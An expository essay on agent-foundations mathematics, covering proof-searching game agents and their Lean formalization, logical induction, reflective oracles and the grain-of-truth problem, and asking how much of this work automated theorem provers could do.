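Without a limit on proof length, the chain of worlds used for modal agents gives the outcome. Let d mean that DupocBot cooperates and c that CupodBot does. Then d ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬d. At world 0 every box is true, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At world 1 and every later world, both boxes are false, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This agrees with the conjecture, but it can't show whether the relevant proofs fit within k characters.

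The two programs are mirror images, but Critch and his coauthors explained why this doesn't prove that they make opposite moves. Exchanging C and D in a program's code doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that the program calls, so one search might succeed where its mirror image fails. If the programs did have to make opposite moves, DupocBot would be the one that defects, since it never cooperates with a defector.

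Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by working in a formal system, S, in which the exchange is exact. S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action. An additional axiom makes one constant 0 and the other 1 but leaves open which is which, and S includes this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is its number of symbols, with every symbol counted equally. The argument then has five steps.

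1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants everywhere. The logical rules work for either constant, the axioms of Peano arithmetic mention neither, and the new axiom turns into its other version. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence, and it has the same length.
2. A sentence refers to a program by its code number, and exchanging the constants doesn't change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and his coauthors therefore write the name of a program as a calculation. It starts from the smaller of two codes, the program's own and its mirror image's, and fills in the two constants as the actions. Exchanging the constants now turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.
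3. When a program searches for a proof of a sentence, its mirror image searches for a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same budget. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail. So if we replace both players in a match by their mirror images, both moves are reversed.
4. If we do this to DupocBot against CupodBot, we get CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the players listed in the other order. This is possible only if the two programs make opposite moves.
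5. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The result holds for every budget, not just large ones. CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, yet neither program finds a proof of what the other does. For any particular k, S can prove both facts, but only with proofs longer than k.

Duclaux and his coauthors claim a solution only for S. In a system that writes C as 0 and D as 1, step 1 fails, and the conjecture would need a different proof. The restriction to S isn't a serious weakness, because the 2022 paper left the choice of system open. But it means that much of the difficulty lay in designing S and the names of programs, after which the proof is short.

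### A mistake in a published example

DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Critch and his coauthors include DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, and answer that both cooperate. This looks right, because CooperateBot never defects.

However, in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the statement DIMCID tries to prove is true whenever DIMCID defects. Let p mean that DIMCID defects against some opponent, and q that the opponent defects against DIMCID. DIMCID defects exactly when it finds a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q).

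A proof of p can be extended to a proof of p ∨ q in a few more lines. If the proof of p is short enough to leave room for those lines, DIMCID finds the longer proof and defects, which makes p true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is then provable for all large k. The argument does not depend on q, so with a large enough budget DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

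Applying the theorem with f(k) = k/2 leaves room for the extra lines. The 2022 paper does this when it proves that DIMCID defects against CupodBot and against itself, so the paper's own method was enough to show that the answer to the exercise was wrong.

A program for modal agents could also have found the mistake. If we drop the budget and take CooperateBot as the opponent, q is false and the equation becomes p ↔ □p. This is the equation for FairBot against itself, whose solution is ⊤, so DIMCID defects. The error took little work to detect, but somebody first had to suspect that an easy exercise was worth checking.

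The correction also settles the sixth open problem, which asks what happens when DupocBot plays DIMCID. For large k, DIMCID defects. The statement that DIMCID cooperates is therefore false, so DupocBot can't find a proof of it and defects too.

### The cost of proving that a search failed

The outcome of some matches depends on whether one program can prove that another program's proof search fails. Duclaux and his coauthors show that a search with budget k can fail without there being a proof of that failure in k symbols or fewer. Their example is AntiBot, a program that does the opposite of what it can prove about itself.

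AntiBot searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate even though S had proved that it defects, which is impossible because S proves only true statements. So the search fails, and AntiBot defects. If, for every failed search, a proof of at most k symbols showed what the program does as a result, there would be such a proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it. So for at least some failed searches, proving what the program does as a result takes more than k symbols.

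AntiBot is a version of the sentence from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, p ↔ ¬□p, with a budget added. In the unbounded case, p has no proof. The statement that AntiBot defects does have one, because S can check the finite list of candidate proofs, but that proof is too long for the budget.

CupodTrollBot is a less artificial example. It defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise it cooperates. DupocBot's code is different, and S can't prove a false statement, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within its own budget that CupodTrollBot cooperates. This requires a proof of at most k symbols that a search with budget k fails.

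Such a proof would come close to proving that S is consistent. If S had a short proof of a contradiction, it could prove anything in a few more lines, including that DupocBot's code is CupodBot's. Proving that S has no proof of this claim within k symbols therefore also proves that S has no proof of a contradiction within roughly k symbols.

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove that Con(n) holds for every n. S can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking each of the finitely many proofs of at most n symbols, but the resulting proof is enormous. Results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák show that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero. Duclaux and his coauthors believe it is still unknown whether a proof of about n symbols exists,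 and they call this question the bounded consistency problem.

If DupocBot finds its proof within k symbols, then S proves Con(n) for some n only slightly smaller than k, with a proof only slightly longer than k. In that case DupocBot and CupodTrollBot both cooperate. If no proof fits within the budget, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. The Lean theorem states both possibilities without assuming either. Showing that DupocBot finds its proof would require solving the bounded consistency problem first.

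The same difficulty affects the fifth open problem, on CupodBot against CIMCIC. CIMCIC, "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates whenever it does. Critch and his coauthors had ruled out one of the four possible outcomes. The other three now depend on two searches:

- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate.
- If CIMCIC doesn't find one but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both programs defect.
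- If both searches fail, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Showing that either search succeeds would also settle the bounded consistency problem. This explains why nobody had answered the question, but it doesn't answer it. The chain of worlds gives the third outcome for the versions without a budget.

The ninth problem is whether PrudentBot has a version with a budget. Duclaux and his coauthors answer it by defining one that makes both of PrudentBot's checks in S with a budget of k symbols. For large k, it defects against CooperateBot, as a prudent program should. Whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot depends on the open question. If it can prove within its budget that the relevant searches fail, it and its opponent cooperate in both cases; otherwise, they both defect.

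So a program that fits the description exists, but nobody yet knows whether it has the property that made PrudentBot interesting. All the programs in the 2026 paper search in S, so this one can't use a stronger system for its second check, whereas the original PrudentBot does. When the proofs are too long for its search, it behaves like the weaker, unbounded PrudentBot that uses Peano arithmetic for both checks. Letting it run the second check in S with an added consistency axiom would probably fix this, because there would then be a short proof that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails.

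The main Lean library covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairings if each program is also paired with its own copy. The library settles 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem as described above. That problem is a precise open question about the length of proofs, so a strong enough prover could attempt it without anyone first clarifying a definition.

Two further problems on the 2022 list would matter more for automation. The seventh is to develop a version of provability logic that records how long each proof needs to be, and the eighth is to use that logic to build a match calculator that returns the budget each program needs. With such a calculator, software could settle many of these matches by the kind of short calculation that works for modal agents. Duclaux and his coauthors had no such procedure and proved a separate theorem for each pairing.

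### What it took to check the theory

The Lean code has about 159,000 lines and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It contains no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Development took about two months, with code changes recorded on 23 days.

Work began with S itself, the encoding of programs and a proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. This took about 23,000 lines. Both the theorem and DupocBot's cooperation with its copy still depended on an unproved hypothesis that Critch and his coauthors had also assumed. Under this hypothesis, verifying a proof inside the system doesn't take too many more symbols than the proof itself. Proving a version of it took another 96,000 lines, about 60% of the project, although all the changes were made on just five days.

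This is D3 again, which also takes most of the work in a formal proof without budgets. The bounded version is harder because it needs a limit on the length of the new proof, and S must be able to prove that limit in general. Duclaux and his coauthors obtained a weaker limit than the 2022 paper had assumed. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the length of the proof that it has such a proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16, where the earlier assumption was a constant multiple of n.

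The weaker limit is enough because the argument uses it only for proofs whose length grows like a power of the logarithm of k, and any fixed power of the logarithm eventually falls below k. But the sixteenth power of log₂ k, for example, stays above k until k reaches about 10^33. The real thresholds could be far lower, but the theorems about large budgets show only that some threshold exists. Nobody could run these searches in practice, so Duclaux and his coauthors work out each outcome by proving what the programs do.

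This limits what the project shows about real agents, and one of the open problems from 2022 concerns it. Critch and his coauthors ask whether two DupocBots with better search methods could finish running on an ordinary computer, and they conjecture that the answer is yes. If the first string each program tried happened to be the right proof, the two would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

The Lean kernel checks the proofs, so readers don't have to go through all 159,000 lines of code. The meaning of the results depends on ten definitions, including those of the axioms of S, the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play an action. Readers also have to trust the definitions in Foundation, the Lean library of logic on which the project builds.

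### Who did what

Duclaux and his coauthors designed the definitions, the statements and the architecture of the code. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models wrote most of the Lean source. Either people or an agent working with the Lean kernel proved the outcomes of individual matches.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, AI tools did not propose or refine hypotheses, interpret experimental results or set the direction of the research. They checked mathematical arguments, gave feedback on methodology, searched and summarized the literature, and helped with the writing. This leaves some doubt about who had which idea. The transposition argument, for instance, is a method of proof, so an AI tool could have suggested it without contradicting the statement. The account is also self-reported, and the paper's effort figures count days and lines of code but not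 hours of human supervision or failed attempts.

Even so, the record is encouraging for one half of the proposal. The theorems are about programs that reason about each other and themselves, and some are new. Within two months, the agents produced machine-checked proofs of them, including a proof of a technical result that earlier work had assumed.

The project is much weaker evidence that a non-agentic prover could do the same. The systems that wrote the Lean code were agents in the software engineer's sense, built on general language models. The project didn't compare them with a narrower prover, so it doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

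*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a Lean formalization of nine programs that run limited searches for proofs about each other. People wrote the proofs of the outcomes, and Lean checked them. A pipeline of language-model agents then proved 40 of the same 45 theorems on its own. The pipeline can also turn a plain-English description of a strategy into a Lean theorem about how the strategy plays.

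The success rate of 40 out of 45 doesn't measure discovery, because people had already proved all 45 statements and shown that the library's definitions were sufficient for the proofs. An agent working on an open question may use its whole budget on a conjecture that is false or that needs a definition nobody has written. Both papers claim to be the first of their kind in Lean, and the later one doesn't cite the earlier, so it isn't clear that either project helped the other.

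The 2026 library would make a good test for non-agentic provers. Researchers could delete the proofs of its 11,000 theorems and lemmas, keep the statements, and give them one at a time to a tree search over Lean tactics. If the search proved most of them, that would show that much of the work does not need an agent. The test would overstate the prover's ability, though, because the list of lemmas already breaks the large theorems into small steps, and the agents probably chose many of those steps. A harder version would keep only the ten definitions and the main theorems, so the prover would have to find the steps between them.

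## Logical induction and reflective oracles as targets for proof search

DupocBot and CupodBot fall back on a default move when their search finds no proof. A better reasoner would assign probabilities to unproved sentences. It would also need a way to predict other agents while they are predicting it. Researchers at MIRI and their collaborators developed logical inductors to assign the probabilities and reflective oracles to handle the mutual prediction. In both cases the main theorem is that such an object exists, so a prover would have to construct one as well as verify it.

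### Uncertainty about logic

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about events such as coin tosses, but it does not allow uncertainty about logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

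I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950, and later authors proposed many conditions that a good reasoner should meet. Its probabilities should be computable and become consistent in the long run. About 30% of the claims it rates at 30% should turn out true. If it has no quick way to work out a distant digit of π, it should assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7.

According to Garrabrant and his coauthors, a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Some of the conditions can be met by a useless program. For example, a program could give every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, then change the probability to 1. In the limit, it gives probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences, but it never raises a sentence's probability before finding a proof.

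### The logical induction criterion

The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The definition uses four terms:

- A deductive process D is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
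- A market P is a computable sequence of price lists. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1.
- A trader T is a sequence of orders. The order for day n, Tₙ, gives the number of shares to buy or sell in finitely many sentences, as a continuous function of the prices up to that day. A trader is efficient if a program can write down Tₙ in time polynomial in n.
- A world W labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it.

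Buying one share of φ on day n is worth 1 − Pₙ(φ) in a world where φ is true and −Pₙ(φ) in a world where φ is false. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the total value, in world W, of all the trades up to day n. A trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to D if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor.

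Suppose A is the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and B is the sentence that it is odd. A trader buys one share of each every day.

| Day | Price of A | Price of B | New in D | Total spent | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.30 | $0.40 | Nothing | $0.70 | −$0.70 | $1.30 |
| 2 | $0.35 | $0.45 | A or B | $1.50 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $0.40 | $0.45 | Not both A and B | $2.35 | $0.65 | $0.65 |

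On day 1 there are plausible worlds in which A and B are both false, so the trader could be down 70 cents. From day 3 on, in every plausible world, exactly one of them is true. The three pairs of shares pay $3 and cost $2.35, so the trader is 65 cents ahead even though nobody has computed the digit.

If the two prices keep adding up to 85 cents, the trader gains another 15 cents a day and exploits the market. If they add up to $1 from day 4 on, the profit stays at 65 cents, which isn't exploitation. The criterion therefore allows early mistakes as long as nobody can profit from them forever.

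The criterion concerns what D can establish rather than what is true. Suppose a list prices every true sentence of arithmetic at $1 and every false one at $0. Let φ be the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which is false but which Peano arithmetic can't refute. A trader can buy a share of φ every day for free. These shares are worth more and more in the plausible worlds where φ is true, and the trader loses nothing in any plausible world, so the trader exploits the list even though its prices are perfectly accurate. No program can compute this list, but a logical inductor's prices also differ from the truth values. Its price for a sentence that D never settles converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

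Requiring orders to be continuous prevents a paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys a share if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the share pays $1. If it is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader keeps the money from the sale. The trader could repeat the bet with a new sentence each time D confirms the last result, and so exploit any market whose prices D can eventually verify. A continuous order can't jump from buying to selling, so there must be a price in between at which the trader does neither.

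### Constructing a logical inductor

"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) proves that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and builds one from three subroutines called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets the day's prices for a single trader whose order it receives in advance. Let V be a possible list of prices for the sentences in the order, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at those prices, with sales counted as negative. Define a new list of prices by

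fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

The function fix raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. For an order with k sentences, fix is a continuous map from a k-dimensional cube to itself, so it leaves at least one point unchanged by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

At that point, the price of any sentence the trader buys must already be $1, since fix would otherwise raise it. Likewise, the price of any sentence it sells must be $0. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 can't make a profit, so the day's trade earns nothing in any world.

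For instance, if a trader orders 0.5 − x shares of χ when the price is x, the map sends every x to x + (0.5 − x) = 0.5, so MarketMaker should set the price at 50 cents, where the trader buys nothing. If a trader instead orders one share at any price, the fixed point is $1.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to calculate the fixed point, and the fixed point may have irrational coordinates. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the sentences in the trader's order matter. The search ends because all prices close enough to the fixed point pass the check. The trader's total gain over all days is less than $1.

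A logical inductor must prevent every efficient trader from exploiting it. Adding the traders' orders together wouldn't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited profits. Budgeter solves this by giving a trader a fixed budget b. It scales down any order that could cost more than the trader has left in some plausible world, and it cancels all further orders once the trader has lost b in such a world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so Budgeter never changes its orders when b is large enough.

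TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. A program can list these traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping the program whenever it takes more steps than the polynomial allows. This avoids having to determine whether an arbitrary program always runs in polynomial time, which no program can do. Each trader on the list enters the firm once for every whole-number budget. If the firm multiplies the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2^−(k+b), its total loss can never exceed the sum of b·2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because that trader's scaled profits grow without limit while the others can lose at most 2. Further adjustments, such as starting the kth trader on day k, let a program compute the firm's order in finite time.

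Each day, the full algorithm works out the firm's order and passes it to MarketMaker, which returns the prices. The firm doesn't exploit a market with these prices, so no efficient trader does.

### From the criterion to its consequences

One consequence is that the price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Garrabrant and his coauthors first sketch this argument with a discontinuous trader, which the definition doesn't allow, and repair it later. The version below uses continuous orders from the start.

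Suppose the price of φ doesn't converge. Then there are two fractions such that the price is infinitely often below the lower one and infinitely often above the higher one. Take 0.40 and 0.60 as an example; any other pair works in the same way. When the price on day n is x, define two numbers:

- uₙ is 1 if x is at most 0.40 and 0 if x is at least 0.45, with a straight line in between.
- vₙ is 0 if x is at most 0.55 and 1 if x is at least 0.60, with a straight line in between.

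Let hₙ be the number of shares the trader holds after day n, starting from h₀ = 0. On day n it buys uₙ(1 − hₙ₋₁) shares and sells vₙhₙ₋₁, which gives

hₙ = uₙ + (1 − uₙ − vₙ)hₙ₋₁.

Since uₙ and vₙ are never both positive, hₙ always stays between 0 and 1. Let S be the number of shares sold up to day n, so that the number bought is S + hₙ. The trader never pays more than 45 cents per share or accepts less than 55 cents, so its cash is at least

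0.55S − 0.45(S + hₙ) = 0.10S − 0.45hₙ ≥ 0.10S − 0.45.

The shares the trader still holds can't have a negative value, so it is never more than 45 cents down in any world. Whenever the price falls to 40 cents, the trader ends the day with one full share. It sells everything the next time the price reaches 60 cents. S therefore grows by at least 1 with each swing and increases without bound, so the trader exploits the market.

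The trader also has to be efficient. The formula for hₙ contains hₙ₋₁ only once, so its length grows roughly in proportion to n when a program writes it out in terms of prices. If the program wrote the purchases and sales separately, as hₙ₋₁ + uₙ(1 − hₙ₋₁) − vₙhₙ₋₁, the formula would triple in length every day and the trader would no longer be efficient. A reader of the prose proof would probably not worry about this, but a proof assistant would require a proof that the trader is efficient.

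Similar arguments show that a logical inductor's prices often become accurate before D contains the proofs. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, and so on. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no proof covers every input. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input. For all large enough n, the price of the nth such claim is close to $1 by day n, even though the run might take far longer than n days. The theorem gives no useful limit on how large n must be.

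The results about self-reference are more delicate. Roughly, a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 95% conditional on its later price being above 95 cents. This kind of self-trust would be a mistake for a sentence stating that its own later price will be below 50 cents. If the later price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, and its probability conditional on that price is close to 0. Conditional on a later price extremely close to 50 cents, its probability is roughly 50%. The theorem avoids the conflict by using continuous conditions, as the definition of a trader does.

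Garrabrant and his coauthors acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to spend computation on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit.

### Reflective oracles

Game theory usually lists the players separately from the rest of the game, although in the real world other people are part of an agent's environment. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) look for a theory that treats the other players as part of the environment. Ordinary programs can't provide this, because a program that could predict every program would have to predict one that does the opposite of what it predicts.

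Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle O, and that outputs 0 or 1 if it stops. The query (M, p) asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0.

These probabilities already account for any answers M gets from O. When neither condition applies, O may answer at random, with any fixed probability of answering 1. If M always stops, this can happen only if M outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

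To see why random answers are necessary, let N be the program that makes the query (N, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that O answers 1, so N outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than ½, N outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, so O must always answer 1 and q must be 1. If q is greater than ½, N outputs 1 with probability less than ½, so O must always answer 0 and q must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q = ½. If N instead queries (N, p), the same argument gives q = 1 − p, so the oracle's answer probability is determined even though N outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

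An oracle now has to satisfy infinitely many conditions of this sort at once. The usual proof that one exists applies Kakutani's theorem, an extension of Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. Brouwer's theorem is also enough if we approach the oracle in stages:

1. Put all the queries in a list. At stage n, stop every program after n steps, and answer 0 to every query after the first n. A candidate oracle is then a list of n probabilities, one for each remaining query, and so a point in an n-dimensional cube.
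2. The probability that M outputs 1 within n steps is a polynomial in those n numbers, so it changes continuously with them. The same is true for output 0.
3. Define a corrected answer to (M, p) as follows. Start with ½. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, add n times the excess. If it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, subtract n times the excess. Cut the result off at 0 and 1. This correction is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some candidate Oₙ is unchanged by it.
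4. Some subsequence of these candidates converges on every query. Let O be the limit. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when it uses O, it already does so within some finite number of steps. It therefore does so with nearly the same excess when it uses Oₙ, for all large n in the subsequence. Eventually n times that excess is more than ½, so Oₙ answers 1, and O does too. The argument for 0 is the same.

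The proof doesn't give a way to compute O, because it doesn't specify which subsequence to follow.

### Games with a shared oracle

The oracle helps in games such as matching pennies, where player A wants the two choices to match and player B wants them to differ. A asks the oracle whether B plays heads with probability greater than ½, and plays heads if the answer is 1. B asks the same question about A and plays tails if the answer is 1.

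If A played heads with probability greater than ½, B would always play tails, so A would too, which is a contradiction. The same argument with heads and tails swapped rules out a probability less than ½, so A plays heads exactly half the time. B must do the same, since otherwise A would always make the same choice. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, which no pair of modal agents can reach.

An agent can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff in an environment that contains the other agents. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle can randomize, and the reflectivity conditions require it to do so consistently for all the agents. Fallenstein and her coauthors use such agents, which choose by standard causal reasoning, as a foundation for classical game theory.

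The oracle can also solve too much of the players' problem by selecting their equilibrium. Suppose both players now want to match, and each plays heads if the oracle answers that the other probably will. Under one reflective oracle both always play heads, under another both always play tails, and under a third both toss a fair coin. If one player's predictions came from the first oracle and the other's from the second, they would never match.

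### The grain-of-truth problem

Reflective oracles also help with players who learn about each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided that each player's initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to what the others will actually do.

The condition is hard to meet for a broad class of strategies. Suppose each player's beliefs cover every computable strategy. The best response to those beliefs is generally not computable, so a player who uses it is playing a strategy that the other players' beliefs don't cover. Adding the missing strategies changes the beliefs, and so changes the best responses.

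Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the grain of truth problem in 2016 using the class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. Programs with the oracle can also compute a mixture of these strategies and a best response to that mixture, so both belong to the class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. In its rock-paper-scissors example, a Bayesian player who has seen an opponent usually choose rock may choose paper, whereas classical game theory recommends choosing at random. With the grain-of-truth property, the players still end up close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

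Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer so that the guesses converge, although it may never be possible to tell that they have settled. The 2025 paper takes this as a reason to think that something like a reflective oracle is at least distantly plausible in the real world. But not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, and the paper describes the assumption that all players use the same one as hard to justify. A better proof would not remove the need for this assumption, because players with different oracles may fail to coordinate at all, as the matching example above shows.

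### What a machine-checked version would need

Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked version of logical induction or reflective oracles. Small projects are easy to miss, though, and the searches that found no formalization of either also missed Berns's Formalized Agent Foundations. Duclaux and colleagues describe only that library's part on modal agents, so it is unclear from their account whether other parts cover these topics.

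Proof assistants already contain some of the necessary mathematics. Isabelle and HOL Light have proofs of Brouwer's theorem, Mathlib has a theory of computable functions, and *Foundation* covers provability. They cover computer science less well. *CSLib* (2026) describes the existing base of computer science in Lean as "currently quite limited" and presents a new library meant to fill this gap.

| Ingredient | Logical induction | Reflective oracles |
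|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point theorem | Brouwer's, for the daily prices | Kakutani's, or Brouwer's with a limit argument |
| Computability | A proof that the market is computable and a list of all efficient traders | Programs that toss coins and consult an oracle |
| Polynomial time | The definition of an efficient trader, and a check for every trader used in a proof | Not needed for existence |
| A formal theory that can describe programs | Only for consequences about halting, consistency or the market's own prices | Not needed for existence |

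The last row is good news for anyone formalizing logical induction, because the existence theorem needs none of the reasoning about a system's own proofs that took up most of the code for the bounded agents. The theorem holds for any computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, and its worlds only have to respect "and", "or" and "not". *Logical Induction* assumes that the theory can represent computable functions only for its results on expectations, computation and self-knowledge.

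A Lean project may also be able to avoid defining polynomial time at first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the theory, treats polynomial time as one possible meaning of "efficiently computable" that isn't crucial to the definition. The project could instead allow every trader that a primitive recursive function generates. Mathlib already defines these functions, and they include all the polynomial-time ones. If none of these traders can exploit a market, no polynomial-time trader can either, so proving that such a market exists would also prove the original existence theorem.

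This shortcut doesn't work for all the consequences. To show that every logical inductor in the original sense has convergent prices, one must prove that the buy-low, sell-high trader runs in polynomial time. The 2016 paper mentions such facts briefly, but a formal version would need a library of results about which operations preserve polynomial running time.

Showing that a function is computable also takes more work in Lean than in prose. If someone writes MarketMaker as an ordinary Lean function, Lean may be able to run it, but that doesn't prove the function is computable in the mathematical sense. The project would have to build the entire algorithm from functions already proved computable, or prove separately that each part is computable.

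Reflective oracles need less arithmetic but a new model of computation. Each call to the oracle has a random result, with probabilities that depend on programs that make further calls. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives some idea of how authors divide such work between Lean proofs and assumptions. Lu studies agents with access to an ordinary oracle, which gives fixed answers and doesn't have to predict programs that use it. The Lean code proves that a learning procedure for a finite family of candidate functions always stops and returns a correct solver. It also checks one step of an impossibility proof. Outside the Lean code, Lu assumes the classical theorem that an oracle can't solve the halting problem for programs that use it.

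### Which parts a prover could have produced

Much of the difficulty of logical induction seems to have been in finding the criterion. People had listed desirable properties for more than sixty years, but a prover needs a formal statement to start from. The criterion is one such statement, and it implies many of those properties. Its main idea had precedents in the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who justified the laws of probability by showing that anyone who violates them accepts a series of bets that is sure to lose. Garrabrant and his coauthors weakened this standard by considering only bets that an efficient program can find.

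Once the criterion was available, the existence theorem was a reasonable target for proof search. The construction takes up about nine of the paper's more than 120 pages, and its steps are fairly standard. It uses a fixed-point theorem to handle a circular definition and a weighted sum to combine infinitely many competitors. The hard part for a prover would be producing the complete algorithm needed to prove existence. A tree search that applies one tactic at a time would have little guidance until it had found something like the three subroutines. An agent that can propose its own lemmas, like AlphaProof Nexus, seems much better suited to this.

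A narrower prover might do well with the subroutines already specified. Proving the fixed-point lemma for MarketMaker takes one clever formula (fix), Brouwer's theorem and a short calculation. The consequences are even better targets, because most of them can be proved by constructing a trader that profits whenever the desired property fails. Once someone writes down uₙ, vₙ and hₙ, proving convergence takes only a few lines of algebra. There are also dozens of these theorems, so a prover could be useful without proving all of them.

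But the proof did influence the definition. Garrabrant and his coauthors require continuous orders so that Brouwer's theorem applies. A prover given the criterion with discontinuous traders could in principle have found the trader that bets on χ and proved that no suitable market exists. This would have shown that the definition needed changing, but not that continuity was the right change.

Reflective oracles follow a similar pattern. No oracle can always predict correctly, and the proof, which uses the program N as a counterexample, is a few lines that a modest prover might well find. Someone then had to decide that consistency was worth allowing random answers at the exact threshold. After that decision, the existence proof applies known theorems, and the results for particular games are short calculations.

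The grain-of-truth problem is the exception, because it could be stated precisely before anyone had solved it. One could have asked a prover for a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also contains the best responses to beliefs spread over the whole class. But the known answer uses reflective oracles, so the prover would have had to invent them or something equivalent. A formal statement can therefore still leave most of the conceptual work to whoever proves it.

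To test these judgments fairly, we could give a prover the 2016 criterion without the proof that it can be satisfied, and ask for a logical inductor. A general language model has probably seen the published construction in its training data, so success would mainly show that it can formalize a known argument. A prover trained only on formal libraries would be a better subject if those libraries don't contain a version of the theorem. Someone would first have to define markets, traders and exploitation in Lean without revealing the three subroutines used in the construction.

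## Who supplies the definitions and the theorems to prove

A prover needs a formal statement before it can start. In agent foundations, people have so far supplied most of these statements and the definitions they depend on. The main objection to the proposal is that supplying them is nearly all the work, so a machine that only proves theorems would save very little.

### A week or a month ahead

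The objection comes from the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue about the theorem-proving oracle. Bob has agreed that Alice's final design, which only certifies theorems chosen in advance, might be safe. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and adds that the oracle might take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's work doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis. He says its researchers very rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it follows from the axioms, and that this has never lasted more than about seven days. If they had always had the oracle, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be "maybe a week or a month ahead".

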